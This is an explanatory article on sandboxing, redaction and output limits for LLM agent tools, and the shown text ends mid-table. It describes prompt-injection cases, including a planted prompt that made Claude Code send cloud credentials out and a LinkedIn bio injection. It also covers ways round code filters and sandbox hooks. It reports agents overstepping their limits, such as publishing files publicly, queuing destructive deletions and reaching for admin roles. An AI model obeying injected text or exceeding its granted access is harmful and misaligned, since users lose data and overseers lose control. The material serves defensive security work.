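# Sandboxing code execution, file processing and web browsing for LLM tools, with redaction and size limits on their output

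## What happens when a language model calls a tool, and what can go wrong

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or load a web page, so software around the model does these things when the model outputs a request for them. Each operation the software offers the model is called a tool. Sandboxing a tool means running it in an environment that limits, from outside the tool, what it can read, write, contact and consume. Redaction removes or replaces sensitive values in the text a tool returns, and truncation cuts that text at a fixed length.

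Sandboxing, redaction and output size limits became important once models began to work as agents, taking many steps on a task with little supervision. A model that calls a tool can do anything the tool allows, even if it has misread the task or been manipulated by an outsider.

### The tool loop

The request that a model writes is a tool call: the name of a tool and the arguments for it, in a fixed format. The software that carries it out is the harness. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, treat an agent as a model operating inside a harness, which determines what the model can access and how it may act. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of the company's documentation for developers, gives the loop in five steps:

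1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs each call.
4. The harness sends a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool output.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model answers without calling a tool, or stops for another reason such as a length limit.

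The model takes no part in step 3. It receives a description of each tool and, later, the result, so whoever runs the tool has to impose any restrictions on it. Most tools run in the developer's own application, while Anthropic runs some, such as web search, on its own servers. Even within one product, a sandbox may not cover every tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies only to the command-running tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

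In step 4, the harness adds each tool output to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. In Codex, the harness resends the whole history with every request. A page that the agent fetched on its third call is therefore still there on the thirtieth, along with any password or hostile instruction in it, unless the harness has shortened the history. The context also has a maximum length, called the context window, which is measured in tokens of roughly four characters of English each. Bolin points out that an agent making hundreds of calls could exhaust it, and long output takes up space in it well after the call that produced it. A loop without limits may also never end. Production harnesses therefore cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the running time, according to Zhou and colleagues.

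### An example: a spreadsheet and a web page

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of customer orders and asks an agent to total the orders by region, then check a population figure in the spreadsheet against a statistics office's web page. The model calls a file parser, which turns the spreadsheet into text. The model reads the column names and a few rows, then writes a short script to compute the totals, which the harness runs. Finally, the model calls a page fetcher, compares the two population figures and writes its answer.

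Suppose also that all this happens on the user's laptop without restrictions. The script runs with the user's permissions, so it can read every document in the user's home directory, including any keys and passwords that other programs keep there. It can also overwrite or delete those files, including the original spreadsheet. It can contact any address on the internet or the office network, use up the laptop's memory, or run until somebody stops it.

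The file parser processes data that somebody else chose, and a flaw in the parser can give that person the same access that the script has. Even a parser without flaws may follow a link inside the file to another file or address, or unpack a small upload into an enormous one.

The page fetcher can load any address that the laptop can, which may include internal pages closed to the public. Although it is meant for reading, it also sends data out, because a web address can contain data and whoever runs the server sees the address that the fetcher requested.

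A tool running on a company's server can access different data, and the risk is often greater, because that data may include other customers' files and the service's own passwords. The job itself needs only one file, a few seconds of processing and one web page.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers.

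Users can misuse an agent through carelessness as well as malice. They may want it to skip a check they find annoying, or may order a destructive command without understanding it. They can also pass on an attacker's instructions without realising it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one instruction told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model had little sign of an attack, because the request came from the legitimate user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped it.

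Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives three internal examples. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check that reviews each tool call before the harness runs it stopped all three. Anthropic's engineers do not expect the problem to fade as models improve, because more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

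Outside attackers get in through tools, files or the network. Some exploit ordinary software flaws, such as a bug in the parser. Others attack the model by writing text for it to read.

Asking the user to approve each action does not reliably prevent these problems. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request to run a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automated check did far better but still missed 11% of the same commands. Limits on the environment do not depend on anyone's attention or on the cause of the problem. Anthropic notes, for example, that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether a user, a model or an attacker is responsible.

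### Prompt injection

In 2026 a software developer who was tired of automated messages from recruiters added an instruction to their LinkedIn profile, telling any AI that read it to address them as "My Lord" and write in the Old English of the year 900. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* reports that the developer then received a message about a job that greeted them as "My Lord" and continued with a paragraph of more or less Old English. The recruiter's software had given the model the profile as material for the message, and the model had followed part of it as an instruction.

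This is prompt injection, in which text in a prompt, file, page or tool result gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is "indirect" when the text arrives in content the model processes, as it did here. The software developer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

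David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that comparing the two is dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented. A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the data, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched page as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next. Developers can train a model to give instructions priority, or can mark which passages are data. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that such measures will ever remove the risk. He advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

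In the spreadsheet task, hostile text could be in a cell, the file's name or a part of the web page that visitors don't see. Web pages with injected instructions are rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page's code that browsers do not display. A separate scan by Google found mostly pranks, attempts to win better treatment in AI summaries and requests that AI systems stay away. Malicious cases were few and crude, but they rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's scan left out most social media, so it would have missed the LinkedIn profile.

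How often planted instructions work depends heavily on the model, the harness and the attacker's persistence. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) placed them in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output, then tested 19 models on 40 realistic tasks. On average, they influenced the model's actions in 19.6% of attacked runs. Many of the models were old or small, and the harness was bare. Of 456 successful attacks replayed in Claude Code and Codex, 22.4% succeeded again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts. All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

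The best recent figures are much lower. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the automated check, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check in Codex. That is an improvement, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker can adapt and try again. On another benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive ones. Within weeks of the Trajectory Labs result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting harmful code past Claude Code's check in 80% of his attempts, and concluded that unattended agents should run in a sandbox (Willison, 2026).

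### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection can lead to data theft when an agent has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with outside systems. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker's text can then direct the model to find the private data and send it out. If any of the three conditions is missing, the theft fails.

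The spreadsheet task meets all three conditions even though nobody did anything reckless. The orders are private, a stranger wrote the web page, and the page fetcher sends requests to outside servers. The fetcher alone meets two of the conditions, because it brings in the hostile text and carries data out in the addresses it requests. Anthropic had foreseen this in its Claude chat product and let the fetcher load only addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned, plus links on pages it had already loaded. Willison (2026) described how the researcher Ayush Paul used the permission to follow links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

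Of these conditions, Willison favours restricting the tool's ability to send data out, because this reduces its usefulness least (*30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*). He welcomes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outbound requests. Injected text can still reach the model, so a hostile page can still distort an answer.

The trifecta describes only data theft, but prompt injection can also do damage without sending any data off the laptop, for example by having the agent overwrite the spreadsheet. Meta's Agents Rule of Two therefore widens the third condition to cover any change of state as well as outside communication. Under this rule, an agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions in one session until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

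### Limits on what a tool does and on what it returns

A sandbox limits what a tool can do, while redaction and truncation limit what it returns, so neither can replace the other. Even if the script has no network access and can read only the uploaded file, it can still print the whole customer table, or a password somebody left in a cell, and the harness will copy that output into the context. The harness then sends the text to the model's provider with each later request, and the model could pass it to the page fetcher, which does have network access. Redacting the output would keep the data out of the context, but it wouldn't stop a script from deleting the file.

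Indirect injections also arrive through tool output. In Claude Code and Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, Anthropic routes tool calls through software that can inspect results before they enter the context. The company acknowledges that this inspection adds delay and misses some attacks. It prefers to check results at this stage because, after a malicious result has caused the agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

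### Why filtering the code does not replace isolation

A harness could instead check the model's script before running it and refuse anything dangerous. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* argues against relying on this, using an example much like the spreadsheet task. PandasAI is a software library that turns a question about a table into Python code and runs it. It filtered the code first, but NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, got past the filter. Trusted libraries had loaded other libraries, and the generated code could reach dangerous functions through them. An attacker who could influence the question could therefore run commands on the application's machine.

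An outside researcher reported a first problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released fixes that July. In November they confirmed that the fixes stopped the original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent them an updated one that got past the fixes. The flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025. The maintainers also added a safety check by a language model, which NVIDIA considers open to the same kind of evasion. They also added an extension that runs the code in a container, separate from the application.

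A filter has to predict what a program will do from its text, and Python offers too many ways of writing the same operation for any list to cover. David C objects on similar grounds to blocking known phrases in injected text, since an attacker can always rephrase. Isolation doesn't depend on such predictions, because a script with no route to the network can't reach it however the code is written. NVIDIA would keep filtering as an extra layer because it stops opportunistic attacks, but would not rely on it for safety. Isolation doesn't protect what is inside the sandbox, so a script confined to the uploaded spreadsheet can still ruin the spreadsheet. How well a sandbox contains a script also depends on the type of sandbox.

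## Kinds of isolation: process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's software a confined program can reach. A process sandbox lets the program call the host's kernel directly but restricts what those calls can do, while a virtual machine gives the program its own kernel. Stronger separation usually means slower execution, higher memory use or less convenience, and it has no effect on tools that run outside the sandbox.

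### Why limits belong below the harness

A harness can check each command against a list of permitted ones before running it. In the spreadsheet task, the command might run a Python script. Once Python starts, it can open files, contact other computers and start other programs (subprocesses) without going back to the harness. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the reason checks in the application are not enough. Attackers commonly use a permitted program to start a forbidden one.

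Lists of permitted commands are often loose. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It counted 5% that allow any command and another 43% that allow an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because an interpreter runs whatever script it receives.

All these programs still need the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. Each request to the kernel is known as a system call. Restrictions applied to system calls cover the script and everything it starts. Claude Code and Codex both limit their shell commands this way. If Codex starts a package manager or a test runner, for example, that program inherits the same restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

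The code that enforces a rule also needs protection from the code it restricts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four general-purpose agents that people run on their own machines: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The paper compares the model to an untrusted user of an operating system and the surrounding software to the kernel. In all four agents, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. Operating systems separate such functions so that an attacker who takes over the text processing cannot also switch off the file checks.

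### Four levels of separation

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the main options for people who run Claude-based agents:

| Type | What receives the program's system calls | Isolation strength | Performance overhead |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, with extra rules | Good | Very low |
| Container | The host's kernel | Depends on the setup | Low |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Excellent if correctly set up | Medium to high |
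| Virtual machine | A guest kernel | Excellent if correctly set up | High |

The "good" in the top row refers to Anthropic's own sandboxing tool and reflects its safe default settings. A process sandbox isn't inherently stronger than a container, since both run the program on the host's kernel.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the host's kernel applies to one program and its subprocesses. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, which Apple builds into the system. The harness starts each command under a profile that lists what the command may do.

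On Linux, developers combine several kernel features to sandbox a process. Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a command inside namespaces, which give the command its own view of the files and the network. The command cannot see folders outside that view. Seccomp filters system calls, and Landlock restricts which files a process can open. By default, Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux and its own sandbox on Windows, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. On Windows, Claude Code's built-in sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment.

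A process sandbox starts almost instantly and needs no separate disk image. Its main drawback is limited compatibility. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists programs that do not work inside it, including Docker, the container software. Ubuntu 24.04's default security policy also stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An organisation that depends on the sandbox therefore has to change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to continue.

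The main weakness is the shared kernel. Permitted system calls go to the same kernel that runs the rest of the machine, so a bug in how it handles one could give the program control of the host. The developers of gVisor, a competing approach, describe a program sandboxed this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". They also point out that a filter works well only if it is tailored to a particular program. A coding agent may run almost any program, so its filter has to permit most system calls, which leaves most of the kernel exposed.

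### Containers

A container uses the same Linux namespaces, but it normally starts from its own disk image instead of the user's system. It has its own process list and network connections, and it contains only the files somebody has put there. The user's documents and passwords are absent unless somebody mounts the host folder that holds them, which makes it visible inside the container.

A container's protection depends on its settings. In the hardened configuration that Anthropic recommends, the agent runs without administrator rights, cannot change system files and has no direct network connection. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default, and an operator can block more. A single mistake in the settings can undo all of this. If the container can reach the socket that programs use to control Docker, code inside it can in effect take over the host.

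Even a well-configured container shares the host's kernel. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that ordinary containers are too weak for agent-generated code, because the code needs only one kernel vulnerability to escape. He recommends gVisor or Kata Containers; the latter uses virtual machines.

### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, looks like an ordinary application from the host's side, but it handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself. To make that possible, gVisor's developers rewrote Linux's system calls, file systems, memory management and network functions from scratch. They used Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits.

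If the script requests its own process number in an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the request. Under gVisor, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table, and the request never reaches the host's kernel. For requests that do need the host, such as reading a file that the operator has shared with the sandbox, the Sentry makes its own system call from a small permitted set instead of passing on the script's call. To escape, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which have no code in common.

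Older tools inspected each system call and then passed it to the real kernel, where an approved call could still trigger a bug. In a program with several threads, another thread could also change the request after the check. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the Sentry avoids both problems by carrying out the request itself.

The extra work slows some programs far more than others. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files take 10 to 200 times as long. The spreadsheet script would hardly slow down, because it opens one file and then calculates. Installing a large software package, which can involve thousands of small files, might take many times longer. A program also can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

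gVisor leaves some risks to the host. It relies on the host's own mechanisms to stop a program from using up memory or processor time. It cannot prevent side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another program's data from, for example, the timing of a processor they share. It also does not protect anything the operator places inside the sandbox, so its developers recommend a separate sandbox for each customer.

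### Virtual machines

In a virtual machine, the program runs on a complete guest operating system. The guest kernel handles the program's system calls, while a hypervisor, with help from the processor, isolates the guest from the host. The hypervisor takes control only on certain events. A bug in the guest kernel therefore does not by itself give an attacker access to the host.

Traditionally, the host must reserve memory and processor capacity for each virtual machine and boot a second kernel. Firecracker reduces this overhead by leaving out most of the simulated hardware. According to Anthropic, it can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Kata Containers gives each pod (the unit in which the cluster software Kubernetes runs containers) its own small virtual machine, so operators can keep using their container tools. Podala Narasimha also describes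 a Kubernetes project called Agent Sandbox, which can keep a pool of sandboxes ready so new sessions do not have to wait for one to start.

NVIDIA says that virtualisation often adds only modest overhead compared with calling the model. This claim is plausible for an agent, since a delay of an eighth of a second matters little if the model takes several seconds to write its next request. It is less convincing for a laptop with little spare memory.

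Specialists disagree about whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation and describes gVisor's guarantees as different and potentially weaker. gVisor's developers reply that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor and simulated devices, which can be more complex than a system call and have had exploitable bugs. They have an interest in defending gVisor, but Anthropic gives the two the same rating and makes the same point about device code. None of these sources offers a measured comparison. Most operators gain more security by moving away from a shared kernel than by choosing one of these options over the other.

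### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format for a simple imaginary processor, and a runtime on the host translates the instructions. A WebAssembly program cannot make system calls and can use only the functions that the runtime provides. If the runtime offers no function for opening network connections, the program cannot open one.

WebAssembly starts in under one millisecond and uses less than 1 MB of memory, against roughly 10–50 milliseconds and 10 MB for a Docker container, according to the blog post *Agent Runtime Isolation*. These are one blogger's round numbers, but they indicate the scale of the difference. The post also lists the host kernel's exposure as "none", which is too generous because the runtime runs on the host and could contain bugs. The bigger obstacle for agents is that somebody must first compile each program for WebAssembly. WebAssembly therefore suits small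 calculations, such as the order totals, better than a coding agent that needs a project's existing compilers and test tools.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates each of its main agent products differently, depending on where the code runs and who supervises it.

The chat product, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers and discards the files when the session ends. No code runs on the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. This setup also prevents Claude from working directly in the user's folders or keeping a workspace between sessions.

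Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because it needs the developer's files and programs. At launch it could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw users paying less attention to the approval requests. Anthropic then added a process sandbox that lets commands write only in the workspace and blocks the network by default.

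A process outside this sandbox still decides whether to sandbox each command. If a command fails because of the restrictions, Claude can ask to run it again without them, and the user decides. Injected text or a tired user's approval can therefore still lead to a command running outside the sandbox. Administrators can switch off the option to rerun commands without restrictions.

Claude Cowork serves office workers, many of whom cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgement and gave Cowork a virtual machine, using the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. On the host, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's configuration folder. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained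 full control of the guest.

At first, Cowork's whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. This isolation was strict because no outside process had the authority to grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network connections of the code that the agent runs. But the virtual machine no longer confines the loop, so an attacker who exploited a bug in the loop's software would now be on the host. Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some had to work with programs on the host. These servers now run like any other software the user installs.

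Isolation also kept companies' security teams from monitoring activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Many companies use endpoint detection software, which checks the processes on each computer for signs of an attack. The virtual machine appears to this software as a single process whose contents it cannot inspect. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. A process sandbox reduces the problem because its commands run as ordinary processes on the host.

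### How Codex combines a sandbox with approvals

Codex has separate settings for what a command can do and when the agent must ask for approval. By default, commands can write in the workspace but cannot use the network, and Codex asks the user before exceeding these limits. The user can instead send these requests to a reviewing model. OpenAI's reviewer checks only actions that need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox, and not what happens inside it.

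Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on tool calls. A classifier, itself a language model, examines shell commands, page fetches and calls to outside tools, even when they would not cross a sandbox boundary. This catches some harm that a sandbox would allow, but it gives the classifier many more decisions to get right.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs each task in a container on the company's servers. Codex can use the network while it installs the software a project needs, then works offline unless the user allows otherwise. On a developer's own machine, Codex's bubblewrap sandbox can fail inside a Docker container, because Docker may block the kernel features it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises switching off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container. It warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including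 the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

### Tools that often run outside the sandbox

NVIDIA finds that many agents apply the sandbox only to shell commands. File editors and search tools often run in the harness itself, under its own permission checks. Several kinds of helper program also tend to run unconfined:

- hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as when the user submits a prompt
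- local tool servers, which connect an agent to other software, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol
- scripts that come with "skills", or packaged instructions for particular tasks

Claude Code shows how this can mislead a user. According to University of Vermont guidance, Claude Code can reach files through built-in tools that run inside its own process or through shell commands that run as separate processes. Its built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands, so a sandbox rule against reading a folder does not stop the built-in file reader from opening it, and a sandbox rule about websites does not apply to the built-in page fetcher. Anthropic says these tools follow separate permission rules, while hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox also covers its built-in file operations.

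Hooks have caused vulnerabilities. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's files affect Claude Code before the user had said whether to trust the project. In the most direct case, a settings file in a downloaded project defined a hook, and Claude Code ran it when it started. A sandbox for the agent's shell commands doesn't protect against this, because the hook isn't one of those commands. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's configuration.

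Running the entire agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a process sandbox is a more complete solution, because the same limits then apply to hooks, file tools and local servers. Anthropic advises this for anyone who turns off permission prompts, and considers the built-in shell sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work. The agent still needs access to its own settings and to the model's provider from inside the sandbox. If it can change those settings, it may be able to install a hook that later runs unconfined, so the sandbox must also restrict which files the agent can write.

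### How many coding agents isolate their commands

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) reports where 13 open-source coding agents run their commands, based on a reading of their source code. Only six run them in a sandbox or container. Codex uses process sandboxing, while SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover and Prometheus use Docker. None of the 13 relies on gVisor, a virtual machine or WebAssembly.

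Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode run commands on the user's machine without isolation. Each command in mini-swe-agent runs in a new process, but this doesn't restrict what the command can reach. Cline keeps a hidden version history so that users can undo changes to the workspace, but this can't retrieve data that has left the machine. Moatless Tools keeps its file edits in memory while it compares possible solutions. Agentless never lets the model run its own commands, so it has little need for isolation.

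All five agents that use Docker are in the group Rombaut classes as built mainly for automated benchmark tests. Of the five designed for interactive use on a developer's own computer, only Codex isolates its commands. OpenCode and Gemini CLI, which have the most GitHub stars in the survey, do not. Isolation is therefore least common among the agents most likely to run on a computer that holds somebody's personal files and passwords.

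These agents use other protections. Gemini CLI and OpenCode have rules about which tools need approval, Cline can block dangerous shell operators, and Aider relies on the user to choose the files and review each change. Rombaut's abstract lists isolation among the features on which designs agree, but in his detailed results he concludes that interactive agents have no common standard for isolation. He examined one version of each agent in early 2026, so some have probably changed since. He had to exclude Claude Code because its source code was not public.

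### Approving actions and isolating them

The main argument for isolation over approval is that users approve almost every request, as described earlier. Anthropic put the approval rate in Claude Code at about 93% in May 2026, and it later reached 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. The paid testers' approval of dangerous commands is stronger evidence of it. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to refuse when a question seems worth their attention.

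Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure measures interruptions and does not directly measure attacks or accidents. The safety benefit is that a sandbox's limits hold even when nobody is paying attention.

Auto mode also reduces prompts, but it can misjudge an action. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. That is only about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

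After the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

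Approvals are still necessary because a sandbox cannot distinguish a useful change inside the workspace from a ruinous one. It also has little effect on tools that act outside it, such as one that sends an email or changes a live database. OpenAI always requires approval when a connected tool marks an action as destructive. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and acknowledges that auto mode may be less safe than manual approval for someone who reads every request.

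Approval can also allow exceptions, and NVIDIA is stricter about these than some products. It wants certain actions forbidden outright, ordinary work in the workspace allowed without asking, and a new approval each time the agent needs anything else. Claude Code, by contrast, can remember a network permission for later use. NVIDIA objects to remembered approvals because an attacker can later exploit permission that a user gave for a legitimate reason. Its rule makes each action safer but brings back some of the repeated requests that wear users down, so it works best if the sandbox already permits nearly everything the task needs.

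### Standard components and custom ones

Anthropic reports that the standard sandboxing technologies in its products (hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp) all held, while software it had written around them failed. The most serious example was a custom proxy that let data out through an approved address. Another fault in Anthropic's own code made Claude Code read project settings too early. Anthropic says the standard components held because skilled attackers had tested them for years, whereas nobody outside the company had tested the new ones.

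This is one company's account of the failures it knows about, and attackers may have found easier routes than the kernel. Standard components do fail. gVisor's developers cite Dirty Cow, a Linux bug that let ordinary programs gain control of system memory, and a flaw that affected the Xen hypervisor. But standard components have many users who find and fix faults, and a company's own proxy does not. A team building an agent should therefore use an established sandbox, keep it updated and concentrate its own review on the code that connects the sandbox to everything else. Anthropic did this before launching code execution in claude.ai, putting most of the security work into network settings, authentication between internal services and the software that manages the containers.

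## Limits on reading and writing files

A sandbox's file rules set which folders a command can read and which it can change, and the kernel applies them to every process the command starts. Reading and writing need separate rules because they cause different harms. A bad write can destroy work or leave behind code that runs later, while a read can expose private data. NVIDIA treats blocking writes outside the workspace as mandatory and blocking reads there as recommended.

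### Writes outside the workspace

A computer runs some files automatically. For example, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) runs a startup file in the user's home directory each time the user opens a terminal. If injected text causes an agent to change that file, the changed file runs outside the sandbox, with the user's full permissions, the next time the user opens a terminal.

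NVIDIA also warns about settings files in the home directory. Git, which tracks changes to a project, reads one of these files, and changing an address in it can send private data to an attacker. An attacker could also put an altered copy of a common program, such as Python, in a folder where the shell looks for programs. Anthropic adds that unrestricted file writing can undo network limits, because a command without network access may be able to tamper with software that has it.

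When their sandboxes are on, Claude Code and Codex let commands write only to the workspace, temporary folders and any folders the user adds. Codex's sandbox is on by default, but Claude Code's is off. Claude Code's built-in editing tools run outside its sandbox. A separate setting, also off by default, prevents them from writing outside the workspace, except to some of Claude Code's own files.

According to OpenAI, Codex checks at startup whether the folder is under version control, and recommends letting the agent write there if it is and read-only access if it isn't. This is sensible because version control lets the user undo a bad edit. A folder of customer orders probably has no version control, so Codex would recommend read-only access for the spreadsheet task.

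Files inside the workspace can also run later. In *Permissions*, a page of its Codex documentation, OpenAI advises care with scripts, build steps and shared folders, because other people or tools may run their contents outside the sandbox. A coding agent has to write scripts, so a sandbox cannot forbid it. Anthropic gives a similar warning about commands that a user exempts from Claude Code's sandbox. If an exempted command runs a script from the workspace, Claude can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access.

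### Configuration files inside the workspace

Some files in the workspace control the agent. They may set which commands need approval, define hooks, start local tool servers or hold standing instructions for the model. A sandboxed command that can change these files can loosen its own limits or add a hook that the harness later runs outside the sandbox.

These files are often shared as part of a project, and NVIDIA points out that a malicious hook added to a shared project can affect everyone who downloads it. The damage can also last, because the agent reloads its standing instructions in each new session. NVIDIA therefore wants the harness to block every change the agent tries to make to these files, without letting the user approve it. Only the user should edit them, by hand.

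Codex keeps git's own folder read-only, along with the folders `.codex` and `.agents` where they exist. Claude Code's sandbox protects a longer list:

- its own settings, hooks and skills
- the file that defines a project's tool servers
- shell startup files
- the settings of common code editors
- git's hooks and settings

No rule can exempt a file on this list. Lifting the protection requires switching off file isolation altogether, which a project's own settings cannot do. The list omits `CLAUDE.md`, the project's file of standing instructions, which NVIDIA would also protect. Many users have the agent write that file, so blocking changes to it would be inconvenient.

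Protecting files already causes some inconvenience. When a user switches between versions of a project, Git may need to replace a protected file, and the command fails inside the sandbox. Claude may offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and the user can agree. NVIDIA's rule would not allow that exception.

Files that do not exist yet are harder to protect. Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's Linux sandbox left one project settings file unprotected if it was missing at startup. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which Claude Code would run outside the sandbox after a restart. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as high.

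On Linux, Claude Code now puts an empty read-only file in place of a missing one while a sandboxed command runs, and removes it afterwards. If the session is killed before the file is removed, the file remains and can stop the user from saving settings.

### NVIDIA's four tiers

NVIDIA acknowledges that no single list of permitted and forbidden files would suit every agent. It proposes four tiers of rules instead:

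1. An organisation lists critical files outside the workspace that the agent may never touch. Neither a user's settings nor a user's approval can override the list.
2. The agent can read and write in the workspace without asking, except that it cannot change configuration files.
3. Named exceptions allow specific operations that a task needs elsewhere, such as reading one particular key.
4. The harness refuses everything else unless the user approves it, and it asks again each time.

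The table applies these tiers to the spreadsheet task. The workspace is a folder called `orders`, and `~` stands for the user's home directory. The script also needs a list of the towns in each region, which the user keeps in another folder.

| File | Action | Decision |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `~/orders/orders.xlsx` | Read or write | Allow |
| `~/orders/totals.csv` | Create | Allow |
| `~/orders/.claude/settings.json` (agent settings) | Write | Refuse; the user must edit it by hand |
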